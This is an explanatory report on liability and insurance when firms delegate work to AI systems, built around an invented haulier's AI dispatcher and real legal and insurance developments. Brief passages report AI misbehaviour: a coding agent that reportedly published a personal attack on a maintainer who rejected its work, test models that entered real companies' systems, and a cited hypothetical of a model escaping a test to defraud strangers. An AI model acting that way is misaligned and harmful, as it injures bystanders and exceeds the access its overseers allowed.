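Insured patients face a more direct conflict of interest, because an insurer saves money on every wrong refusal that a patient accepts. *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, November 2023) reports on a proposed class action that could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The suit accuses UnitedHealthcare of using a flawed AI program to refuse care to patients in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal health scheme for older Americans. It has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).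 The allegations remain unproven. If they are true, the insurer profited from the program's errors whenever a patient did not appeal, and sick people are badly placed to appeal or look for another insurer.

### The haulier's customers

The invented haulier's customers are businesses that notice when a load does not arrive, so they recover more than most job applicants or chatbot users could. The pile-up costs them $4m, made up of $1.5m in destroyed goods and $2.5m in idle factories. Suppose they get back $2m:

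- $100,000 in refunded delivery charges
- $1.2m in damages for the destroyed goods, with the liability caps cutting off the rest
- $200,000 in penalties for late delivery, which one large manufacturer had written into its contract
- $500,000 in lower rates for customers who threaten to leave

The customers bear the other $2m, mainly because their contracts exclude the cost of idle factories. Their own insurers may cover part of it, but the haulier pays none of this $2m unless those insurers then claim the money from the haulier.

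The haulier now bears $5m of the $10m, or 50%, including its own $3m. If it had to compensate its customers in full, its share would rise to 70%. When delegating saves it $80,000 a year, it stops only if its share is above 80%, so full compensation for customers would not be enough on its own to change its decision.

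## Losses to bystanders and the limits of liability

A motorist hurt by a haulier's lorry has no contract to enforce and can't take their business elsewhere. Their main option is to sue under tort law, which lets people claim damages from whoever wrongfully injured them. A successful claim shifts the loss to the haulier.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most accident claims rest on negligence, so the victim has to show that the defendant was careless. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what American courts generally require: the defendant had a duty of care and broke it, the breach caused the harm and was closely enough connected to it in law, and the claimant suffered damage. Under strict liability, defendants pay for the harm that their activity or defective product caused, even if they were careful.

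Suppose the invented haulier hires the $50,000 reviewer, who cuts the extra risk of a serious failure from 1% to 0.25% a year. A court would probably find that the haulier had taken reasonable care, so under negligence it would owe bystanders nothing for the crashes that still happened. Bystanders' expected loss from those crashes is $7,500 a year (0.25% of $3m). Under strict liability, the haulier would have to compensate them. Negligence gives a firm a reason to take precautions, but a careful firm can still ignore the remaining harm and delegate too much.

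Replacing a person with an AI system may also change what the victim has to prove. Under vicarious liability, employers must generally pay for harm their employees carelessly cause at work, even if they chose and supervised those employees well. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault in law, so it is unclear whether the firm is liable for the system's mistakes in the same way. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, think vicarious liability may suit AI agents as they become more autonomous. Without it, a victim would have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing or supervising the system.

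The difference could matter a great deal to the delegation test, which so far rests on the assumption that the firm bears the same share of a loss whether a person or an AI system caused it. Suppose bystanders would recover $2m of their $3m loss from the haulier after a human dispatcher's mistake, but only $1m after the AI system's. If the yearly chance of a serious failure is 2% with the dispatcher and 3% with the AI system, switching to AI would reduce the haulier's expected annual payments to bystanders from $40,000 to $30,000, even though serious failures would be 50% more common.

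A principal's liability for an agent often depends on how much control the principal has. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that a court that applied this rule naively to AI would reward firms for not controlling their systems. In California, according to *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a state law called AB 316 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defence, though the victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

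### Proving the cause, and harm that nobody foresaw

People hit by the haulier's lorry have a fairly simple claim, because the haulier is liable for its tired driver's mistake. They may never need to mention the dispatching system. If the lorry drove itself, they might have to work out whether the fault lay with the company that trained the model, the company that built the dispatching software on it, or the haulier that set it up. Kolt calls this the "many hands problem". Each company can blame the others, and the victim may have to sue all of them to find out what happened.

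AI agents can keep fuller records than most employees, so the evidence often exists. But the companies hold it, and outsiders know little about how the leading models work. Kolt suggests a more practical way to divide liability, based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

Negligence usually covers only the kinds of harm that the defendant could have foreseen. Yao describes a February 2026 case in which a volunteer software maintainer rejected a contribution from an AI coding agent. The agent then reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had given it wide freedom to work and blog, and did not read the post before publication. The operator could argue that nobody would have foreseen the attack.

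One reply is that courts can ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. Nobody could have predicted that particular post, but it is foreseeable that an unsupervised agent with a blog will eventually publish something harmful. Similarly, a haulier cannot know which driver its AI system will overwork, but it can foresee that a scheduling system will sometimes overwork one. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but notes that it does not settle how to divide the fault between the user and the developer. The reply seems strong enough for most ordinary reliability failures. It is weaker when an agent does something far outside its task, because almost any harm is foreseeable if described vaguely enough.

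### Lost money and small losses

A court may refuse to compensate pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property, even if it accepts that a firm's carelessness caused the loss. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded the steelworks' owner £368 for metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 that the works would have earned from further melts during the power cut.

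Judges fear that one mistake could otherwise make a firm liable to almost anybody. In 1931 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The rule also makes some economic sense, because part of the lost money only moves to someone else. If the haulier's pile-up closes a road, a café there may lose $2,000 of trade, but other cafés gain most of it. If a repair worker stuck in the jam loses a day's pay, however, the loss is real because the repairs don't get done. A rule that refuses both claims therefore leaves some real losses with bystanders.

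Delay also costs each person too little to sue over. If an hour in a traffic jam costs 20,000 people $20 each, they lose $400,000 between them, but no one person has enough at stake to bring a case. A group action would spread the legal costs, but the lawyers would still have to find out who was in the jam and persuade a court to compensate lost time.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell analysed the effect on safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a haulier has $20m of assets and causes $100m of damage, perhaps because its AI system sends a tanker of chemicals through a crowded tunnel. The haulier can pay for at most a fifth of the damage. A 1% yearly risk of such a disaster therefore costs society an average of $1m a year, but the haulier bears only $0.2m of that.

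A firm's incentive to buy safeguards also depends on the legal rule. Suppose a safeguard costs $300,000 a year and cuts the annual risk of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. Society should want it because it prevents $500,000 of expected loss a year. Under strict liability, the firm pays after any disaster, so the safeguard only halves its expected payments. Under negligence, buying the safeguard removes the firm's whole liability because the firm has then taken reasonable care.

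| Firm's assets | Yearly saving from the safeguard under strict liability | Under negligence | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20m | $100,000 | $200,000 | No, under either rule |
| $40m | $200,000 | $400,000 | Only under negligence |
| $100m | $500,000 | $1m | Yes, under either rule |

Negligence can therefore work better than strict liability for a medium-sized firm, provided the court can tell whether the firm took reasonable care. Neither rule gives the $20m haulier enough reason to take that care. Higher damages, such as punitive damages, would not help, because the haulier already cannot pay what it would owe. It also has less reason to buy insurance, since part of each premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

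The haulier can pay for its $10m pile-up, so this gap does not affect the running example. It matters most for small firms that can cause very large damage, and for big firms that put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets.

### The European Union's new product rules

From 9 December 2026, people in the European Union have a stronger claim against companies that make AI systems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products that reach the market from that date, and it counts software as a product. The preamble, in the adopted text of the *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), extends this to AI systems that customers use over the internet and treats their developers as manufacturers. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

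Claimants still have to prove that the product was defective and caused their damage, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A claimant with a plausible case can make the defendant disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
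- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. A developer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control, although member states may remove that defence. The defence may be important for AI, because even developers don't fully understand why their models fail. But a developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, so the liability caps that reduce customers' claims have no effect on these claims.

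The larger gaps are in who can claim and for what. If defective dispatching software caused the pile-up, the directive would treat the losses like this:

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A motorist's broken leg, and wages lost while it heals | Yes |
| A family car that its owner sometimes drives for work | Yes |
| A self-employed plumber's van, used only for work | No |
| Wages lost by someone stuck in the jam | No, because this is pure economic loss |
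| A customer's idle factory | No, because only people can claim, not companies |

Discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability under the directive either, though victims may have claims under other laws.

Most of this liability falls on the developer. A haulier that only uses an AI system is not its manufacturer, so the directive does not directly raise the haulier's share of the loss. That changes if the haulier builds a system for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service.

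In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped victims prove fault, including against firms that use AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims that a delegator was careless still depend on each country's own law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for trying again. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back, with one Green member in favour.

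### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado has addressed how to divide liability between a developer and a firm that uses its system, but only for discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public services. If such a decision breaks the state's discrimination law, the court divides the fault between the developer and the firm according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the firm used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to.

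The rule applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The act does not create a new right to recover the whole loss from one defendant. Suppose a court awards a rejected job applicant $100,000 and puts 70% of the fault on a developer that has gone bankrupt. Unless existing law makes the employer pay the rest, the applicant receives $30,000. But the act cancels contract terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, so a developer with more bargaining power cannot use a contract to pass its share to the employer.

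None of this would help the victims of the haulier's pile-up. They have not suffered discrimination, and the act probably does not cover dispatching, because it excludes routine scheduling and administrative routing.

### How mock jurors moved the blame

Even a good rule for dividing fault depends on the people who apply it. In an experiment published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans acting as jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the user who prompted it, and the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

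Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. They gave the system some share of the blame in 97 verdicts. In 71 of those (73%), at least part of that share later moved to the victim or the user instead of the company.

One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. When the AI system was not an option, the same participant, judging the same facts, assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Many states reduce a victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault. In those states, this change would cut the award on a $100,000 loss from $90,000 to $75,000.

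The 73% figure probably overstates the problem. It counts any blame that the company did not absorb, including cases in which participants raised everyone's share in proportion. After allowing for this, the researchers found such a shift in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). In two of the four stories, the company also did nothing to cause the harm, so blaming the user may be correct. Participants read short texts alone, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with.

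The internalised share depends on who counts as the user. In this scheme, a haulier that buys an AI dispatcher is the user, so blame that moves to the user falls on the delegator and raises its share. Blame that moves to the victim leaves the loss outside the delegator's costs. That happened in 40 of the 97 verdicts, or in 13 of 95 (about 14%) after the proportional adjustment.

The last part of the experiment looked at legal cut-offs, such as rules that deny any money to a victim whose share of the fault reaches 50%. Jurors who learned about a cut-off moved only 10 of 258 verdicts across it, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not heard of one. Most jurors who moved a verdict across a cut-off and gave a reason cited new arguments about the facts and did not mention the money. Telling jurors what their percentages mean is therefore unlikely to undo much of the shift in blame.

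### Harm during testing

In 2026, models that several AI laboratories were testing entered the computer systems of real companies. Nguyen and colleagues mention models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies that bore the harm were bystanders, since they had not agreed to take part in any test. Neither the size of their losses nor any compensation is publicly known.

A year earlier, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) considered a similar case: a model that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. Ball thought few people would dispute that the developer should probably be liable. The principle looks sound, but if a company spends a month checking its systems after a break-in, a court might treat much of the cost as pure economic loss.

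The new European directive would probably not help such a company. It compensates people, not businesses, and a developer escapes liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market or into service. The debate Jahangir describes now includes who should pay for harm done before a system goes on sale.

### The case for and against relying on tort law

An advantage of tort law is that nobody has to predict the harm. Courts deal with injuries as they occur, and can apply existing rules to new technology without waiting for a legislature. Ball thinks this makes tort law reasonably well suited to the variety of harms that people and businesses will cause by using AI. It can also reach firms that no regulator is watching, because victims have their own reason to investigate.

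The same paper makes a long case against it:

- Victims receive only about half of the money that defendants pay out, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. A federal scheme for vaccine injuries is estimated to deliver 85%.
- Most cases end in a settlement or dismissal, so courts set few precedents for other firms to follow.
- Awards for similar injuries vary widely.
- Claimants have a reason to sue the richest company involved, which is often the model's developer, even if another company was more to blame.

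Only some of these problems weaken deterrence. A firm that pays $1m has the same reason to be careful whether the victims keep all of it or half. Erratic awards can average out for a large company that faces many claims, though they could ruin a small one. Suing the richest company does more to weaken deterrence, because a careless delegator may escape liability while the developer pays.

Ball's strongest objection is to making developers pay when their customers deliberately misuse a model. It is a weak objection to holding a haulier liable for carelessly letting an AI system overwork its drivers. For reliability failures, the better argument against tort law is that it leaves so many losses uncovered. Tort law works well when a firm with enough assets physically injures someone who can identify it, but it does much less for 20,000 people in a traffic jam. Raising damages for the victims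 who do sue would be a clumsy way to make up for those gaps.

### The haulier's bystanders

The bystanders' $3m from the invented pile-up can now be divided as follows:

| Loss | Amount | Haulier pays | Why the rest stays with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | $1.7m | $750,000 | Some victims settle cheaply, and others were partly at fault |
| Damaged cars | $500,000 | $250,000 | Drivers further back cannot show which collision did the damage |
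| Delay | $400,000 | $0 | Each loss is too small to claim, and courts might refuse it anyway |
| Emergency services | $400,000 | $0 | The public purse pays |
| Total | $3m | $1m | |

The haulier bears $6m of the $10m, including its own $3m and the $2m it pays back to customers. This is the same 60% share as in the original example, so the haulier still delegates.

Better evidence and tougher courts alone would not change that decision. Even if every claim for injuries and damaged cars succeeded in full, the haulier would pay bystanders $2.2m and its share would rise to 72%, below the 80% at which it would stop.

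## Suppliers and insurers: who pays in the end

After customers and victims have recovered what they can, the hypothetical haulier bears $6m of the pile-up's $10m cost. It can still try to pass some of that to the developer of its AI system or to an insurer. If it succeeds, its internalised share falls, unless the developer or insurer recovers the money from it through higher fees or premiums.

### What developers agree to pay

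Many delegators buy access to a model on the developer's standard terms. These terms usually include a liability cap and an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's damages and legal costs if a third party sues.

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic indemnifies paying customers against claims that its service or their outputs infringe intellectual property, but not against claims for other kinds of harm. It supplies outputs "as is", and customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. A customer with its own claim against Anthropic can recover at most the "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The terms exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, even if Anthropic was negligent and could have foreseen the loss. A haulier that had to hire emergency dispatchers, for example, could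 not claim for their wages.

OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar structure, and the version dated 1 January 2026 keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the developer covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers | Its inputs, and uses that break the rules | Its content, its applications, and uses that break the agreement |
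| Most that either side owes the other | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |

Suppose the haulier pays its developer $30,000 a year. After the pile-up, it could recover at most $30,000 from the developer, which would lower its share of the total loss from 60% to 59.7%.

The cap binds only the two companies, so an injured motorist could still sue the developer. But if the haulier had built its dispatching application on OpenAI's model, it would have agreed to reimburse OpenAI for damages and legal costs from claims related to that application. A court might refuse to enforce that agreement in some circumstances. Otherwise, the haulier would pay for a mistake that the developer may have been better placed to prevent.

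### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi made a case in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers and economists call this party the cheapest cost avoider. It isn't necessarily the party that caused the accident or behaved worst.

Suppose ten hauliers use the same dispatching system, and the developer could cut each one's extra risk of a serious failure from 1% to 0.5% by spending $100,000 a year on better tests. This would prevent $500,000 of expected loss a year across the ten. Hiring a reviewer at each haulier instead would cost the hauliers $500,000 in total, so the developer can remove at least the first half of the extra risk more cheaply. But if its liability is capped at $30,000 per haulier, the tests would save the developer only $1,500 a year in expected payments.

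The hauliers could offer to pay for the tests. Each bears 60% of its own losses, so halving the risk is worth $30,000 a year to it, and together they would pay up to $300,000. A developer that could prove its system was safer could therefore charge enough extra to cover the $100,000. The deal is harder if the hauliers cannot verify the tests, or if each waits for the others to pay.

Even perfect bargaining would leave out the customers and bystanders who bear the other 40%. If the tests cost $400,000, they would still be worth it to society, but the hauliers would not pay for them.

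There is also a reasonable case for caps. A developer may not know whether a customer is using its model to write emails or to route chemical tankers, so it would struggle to set a price that covered unlimited liability. The customer knows what is at stake and can restrict what the system may do without approval. If a haulier lets the system publish schedules that nobody checks, the haulier may well be the party that could have prevented the mistake at the lowest cost. For a fault in the model itself, that party is more likely to be the developer. A cap based on fees applies equally to both mistakes, although OpenAI's exception for gross negligence means it could owe more if it was extremely careless.

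### The CrowdStrike outage

The computer outage of July 2024, caused by a faulty software update rather than an AI error, shows what can happen when a supplier causes far more damage than its contracts require it to pay for. On 19 July, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released an update to its Falcon security software that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Express Tribune's *Delta sues CrowdStrike over July outage that caused major flight disruptions* (2024).

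Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated soon afterwards that the incident had cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5bn to $1.1bn. The estimate leaves out smaller companies and most losses outside the United States.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. It puts its loss at $550m in lost revenue and extra expenses, less $50m saved on fuel, according to 2LT International News. CrowdStrike's lawyer told The Register that any damages would be capped in the "single-digit millions". If that is right, CrowdStrike would pay less than 2% of Delta's remaining $500m loss.

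The outage led to several legal disputes about who should bear the rest:

- **Delta and CrowdStrike.** In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe, in the US state of Georgia, allowed Delta to pursue much of its lawsuit, including a claim of gross negligence. Such a finding could matter a great deal, because courts and contracts often make an exception to a cap for gross negligence. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike reported on the case in its accounts for the quarter to April 2026.
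- **Passengers and CrowdStrike.** Airline passengers sued CrowdStrike for negligence, but a federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the judge held that a federal law deregulating airlines overrides state-law claims related to airline services. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026.
- **Passengers and Delta.** Insurance Journal (2025) reports that five of nine plaintiffs could sue Delta under their contracts for failing to give refunds, and that a different group of five could bring claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. In January 2026 the judge let passengers revive some of the claims that had failed, according to Law360.
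- **United Airlines and an insurer.** United cancelled more than 1,600 flights. In July 2026 it sued Homesite Insurance for $5m, alleging that Homesite alone, out of eight insurers in its cyber programme, had refused to pay, as ch-aviation reports. Mealey's' *Insurer, Airline File Dueling Coverage Complaints Over CrowdStrike Outage* (2026) puts United's claimed losses in the tens of millions of dollars. The insurer replied that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

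The passengers are in the same position as the haulier's bystanders. They had no contract with CrowdStrike and could not recover their losses from it, so their only remaining claims are against Delta. Delta may have to refund them and then be unable to recover most of that money from CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike bore some costs. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, lists $60.1m of expenses from the incident in the financial year to January 2025 and $117.7m in the next, after insurance. Another $18.1m in the following quarter brings the total to about $196m, less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate. Only part of the total could have reached the victims, because it includes legal and professional fees. It excludes the value of concessions that CrowdStrike made to keep customers. The company describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial in amount and expects its insurance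 to cover them entirely.

It would make sense to separate the cost of the CrowdStrike crash from the cost of Delta's slow recovery, since different companies may have been best placed to prevent them. Delta alleges that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, as Stempel reported for Reuters. If so, CrowdStrike could have prevented billions of dollars of damage for almost nothing, which might make it the cheapest cost avoider for the crash. But the other affected airlines recovered faster, so Delta may have been able to avoid some of its own loss cheaply, for example by preparing better for a mass restart. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the US government closed its investigation into Delta's disruption in 2026.

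### How insurance hides a cost or returns it

Insurance moves a loss from the haulier to an insurer that had no part in causing it. Whether this encourages the haulier to take more risk depends mainly on how the insurer sets the premium.

Suppose a policy would pay $4m of the haulier's $6m loss from a serious failure. Delegation adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of such a failure. The insurer's expected claims therefore rise by $40,000 a year, and the haulier's expected uninsured loss rises by $20,000 a year.

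| How the insurer treats the AI system | Rise in the premium | Total yearly cost to the haulier | Effective internalised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | $0 | $20,000 | 20% |
| Charges for the extra expected claims | $40,000 | $60,000 | 60% |
| Has little data and charges heavily | $90,000 | $110,000 | 110% |

If the insurer ignores the AI system when setting the premium, the haulier will delegate for any saving above $20,000 a year, although society benefits only if the saving exceeds $100,000. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else pays for the consequences. If the premium reflects the extra claims, the haulier's incentives are the same as without insurance. An insurer that overcharges can stop the haulier from delegating even when doing so would have saved $105,000.

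Insurers can also inspect a firm and offer it a discount for taking precautions. But a discount might not persuade the haulier to hire the $50,000 reviewer. A reviewer who removed three quarters of the extra risk would save the insurer $30,000 a year in claims and the haulier $15,000 in uninsured losses. Even if the insurer passed on its whole saving, the haulier would gain only $45,000. The insurer has no financial reason to offer more, because it does not pay for outsiders' losses.

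An insurer can do better than this if it finds a cheaper precaution. Suppose a program that rejects schedules without enough driver rest would be just as effective, and would cost $100,000 a year to maintain for ten hauliers together. At $10,000 each, all of them would want it. An insurer that sees claims from many firms may be the first to notice that they need the same check. It can also make the check a condition of the policy, so that hauliers without it have to find cover elsewhere.

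### Why correlated risks are hard to insure

Insurers can offer large amounts of cover because most policies do not produce claims at the same time. If an insurer sells *n* equally large policies, and every pair of them has a correlation of *r*, the standard deviation of the average claim is

single-policy standard deviation × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

The standard deviation measures how much claims typically vary around their average. A correlation of 0 means that one firm's claim doesn't help the insurer predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that all the firms claim together or not at all. As *n* grows, (1 − *r*)/*n* shrinks towards zero but *r* stays the same, so selling more policies cannot remove the risk that the firms share.

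| Number of policies | Share of the variation left if *r* = 0 | If *r* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 44% |
| 100 | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 32% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 32% |

Even a small correlation between firms' failures can make an insurer's annual losses vary much more. In another invented example, 1,000 firms each have a policy that pays $5m after a serious AI failure, with a 1% chance of a claim each year. The insurer expects to pay $50m a year. If the firms' failures are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $16m, so a year that costs $100m would be very unlikely. If the correlation between any two firms' failures is 0.1, the standard deviation is about $158m.

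The standard deviation doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. A correlation of about 0.1 can arise if a tenth of each firm's 1% risk comes from a single fault that would hit all of them. In most years claims would look normal, but about once in a thousand years all 1,000 firms would claim at once, and the insurer would owe $5bn. If it kept $5bn available for that year at an annual cost of 5%, each policyholder would have to pay an extra $250,000 a year, five times its expected claims. Few firms would buy the policy at that price.

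An insurer can limit its losses from a shared risk by capping its total payout for a single event, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or excluding the risk from coverage. Cyber insurers already face this problem with cloud outages because a few providers support so much of their market, as Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026) points out. An insurer has reason to be cautious if it lacks measurements of how strongly the errors of different AI systems are correlated.

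### Exclusions and new policies

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their ordinary policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. Such an exclusion could apply to a dispatcher built on a language model, but perhaps not to older route-planning software.

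Other insurers see AI failures as a new market. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers at Lloyd's of London had launched a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. The policy can pay out if a tool's accuracy falls well below its initial level. That gives the insurer a reason to test the tool before selling the policy, so the buyer may learn about the tool's risks. But a tool that was always slightly worse than a human dispatcher might never trigger a payout on this basis, because its accuracy would not have fallen.

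An insurance exclusion affects large and small firms differently. A haulier with $20m of assets that loses its cover must pay the whole $6m itself, which gives it more reason to be careful. A haulier with $1m of assets could not pay most of that sum, so more of the loss would fall on its victims. Compulsory motor insurance might still pay the injured motorists, but not the customers whose goods were spoiled.

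### Whether insurers can regulate AI firms

Some scholars hope insurers will act as private regulators, because insurers lose money when their customers have accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tries to identify when this works. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that could benefit from a policy of regulation by insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

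Even without insurance, firms may take too little care because they lack the assets to pay damages, expect a government rescue, feel pressure to beat their rivals, or are overconfident. Insurance adds moral hazard, so it reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh that hazard.

Insurers can try to reduce risk by making customers pay part of each claim, charging riskier firms more, monitoring them and refusing to insure firms that ignore safety standards. Insurers have also paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. But some have set premiums too low to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information that might be used against them in court.

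Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a firm's customers. People are especially bad at preparing for rare disasters, and the market does little to discipline a firm that harms outsiders. The market already provides some discipline for small risks and harm to customers, so insurers have less to correct there. By this reasoning, insurance would help the victims of the pile-up more than the shops with late deliveries.

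Several conditions could prevent insurers from realising that benefit:

- **They cannot measure the risk.** Disasters are rare, so past claims reveal little about them. A developer may also change its model several times during a one-year policy.
- **They compete too hard on price.** A careful insurer that demands expensive checks can lose customers to one that asks few questions.
- **They exclude the risk.** An insurer that does not cover AI failures has no claims to prevent, and therefore little reason to inspect anyone's AI system.
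- **The firms that most need supervision do not buy enough cover.** This is most likely if they are judgment-proof.

Trout accepts that insurers will probably not have their full effect on AI developers without government intervention. He prefers a narrow legal requirement for a few major developers to insure against catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, they would buy this cover from a single specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout would not let them use a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it, because the company would in effect be insuring itself.

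A single insurer would face no pressure to cut prices and inspections to win business. The developers that owned the mutual would have some reason to supervise one another, since one company's disaster would raise everyone's costs and damage the industry's reputation. But they would all benefit from low premiums and undemanding inspections, and each might be reluctant to show its unreleased models to a body its competitors own.

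Such a mutual would also do little to spread risk. With five equally large members, the variation under the pooling formula would still be 45% of that for a single policy if their failures are independent, and 53% if the correlation is 0.1. Reinsurers could take on some of that risk, but they would lack the same data. The case for the mutual therefore depends mostly on whether it could find dangerous faults that developers had missed or ignored, and make the developers fix them before a disaster.

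## Testing whether many firms' AI systems would fail together

Insurers need to know how often firms' AI systems would fail together, and they cannot learn this by examining one firm. Ten hauliers might buy dispatching software from ten vendors and still all stop on the same morning, because the vendors could all rent the same model or use different models that make the same mistake.

Concentration risk and correlation risk need separate tests, because an industry can do well on one and badly on the other. Testing for concentration risk means tracing every firm's product back to the suppliers it cannot work without. Testing for correlation risk means running the different systems on the same cases and measuring how often they are wrong together.

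Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen drew this distinction in *The AI Resilience Challenge*, published in November 2026. The researchers interviewed 50 experts, of whom 36 were Zurich executives and 14 were outsiders. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the study sorts AI risks into four zones, depending on how well people understand a risk and how widely its losses could spread:

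- limited losses that people understand and that existing policies can in principle cover
- risks with an identifiable cause that can hit many companies at once
- errors that are hard to understand, where it is unclear who is liable or how the system reached its decision
- systemic risks whose causes and scale hardly anyone could work out in advance

A cloud outage belongs in the second zone. A blind spot that every model shares and nobody has tested for is probably closer to the fourth. Testing can therefore move a risk to a different zone even if it doesn't reduce the risk.

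Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the study does not measure how often joint failures happen or what they cost. Nearly three quarters of the people interviewed work for one insurer. The study is useful evidence of what worries insurers, but not of how large the problem is.

### Tracing each firm's suppliers

A dependency map lists everything a firm's AI system needs to work. Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, suggests recording the model's vendor, the cloud company and region it runs in, the services that handle logins and web addresses, the data store, and the network path between them. For a dispatching system, the map should also include the sources of its road, weather and traffic data.

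One firm's map shows what could stop that firm. To find concentration risk, someone has to combine the maps of all the firms and count how many would stop if a given supplier did. The result for the ten invented hauliers might look like this:

| What the hauliers depend on | Number of suppliers | Hauliers relying on the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatching product | 4 | 4 |
| AI model | 3 | 7 |
| Cloud region | 2 | 9 |
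| Traffic data | 1 | 10 |

The two biggest vendors, with four and three customers, built their products on the same model. Two of the three model developers use the same cloud region. The worst single failure could therefore stop nine or ten hauliers, rather than the four you would expect from counting only the vendors.

The count is only a start, because some shared suppliers matter more than others. Losing traffic data for an hour might only slow some journeys, but losing the model at 5 am, before the day's schedules exist, could keep every lorry in the depot. The map should therefore record how long each firm could carry on without each supplier. Zurich recommends that firms test whether they can keep critical work going, override the AI system or switch to an alternative. A haulier could turn the system off on a quiet day to see whether its staff can still get the lorries out.

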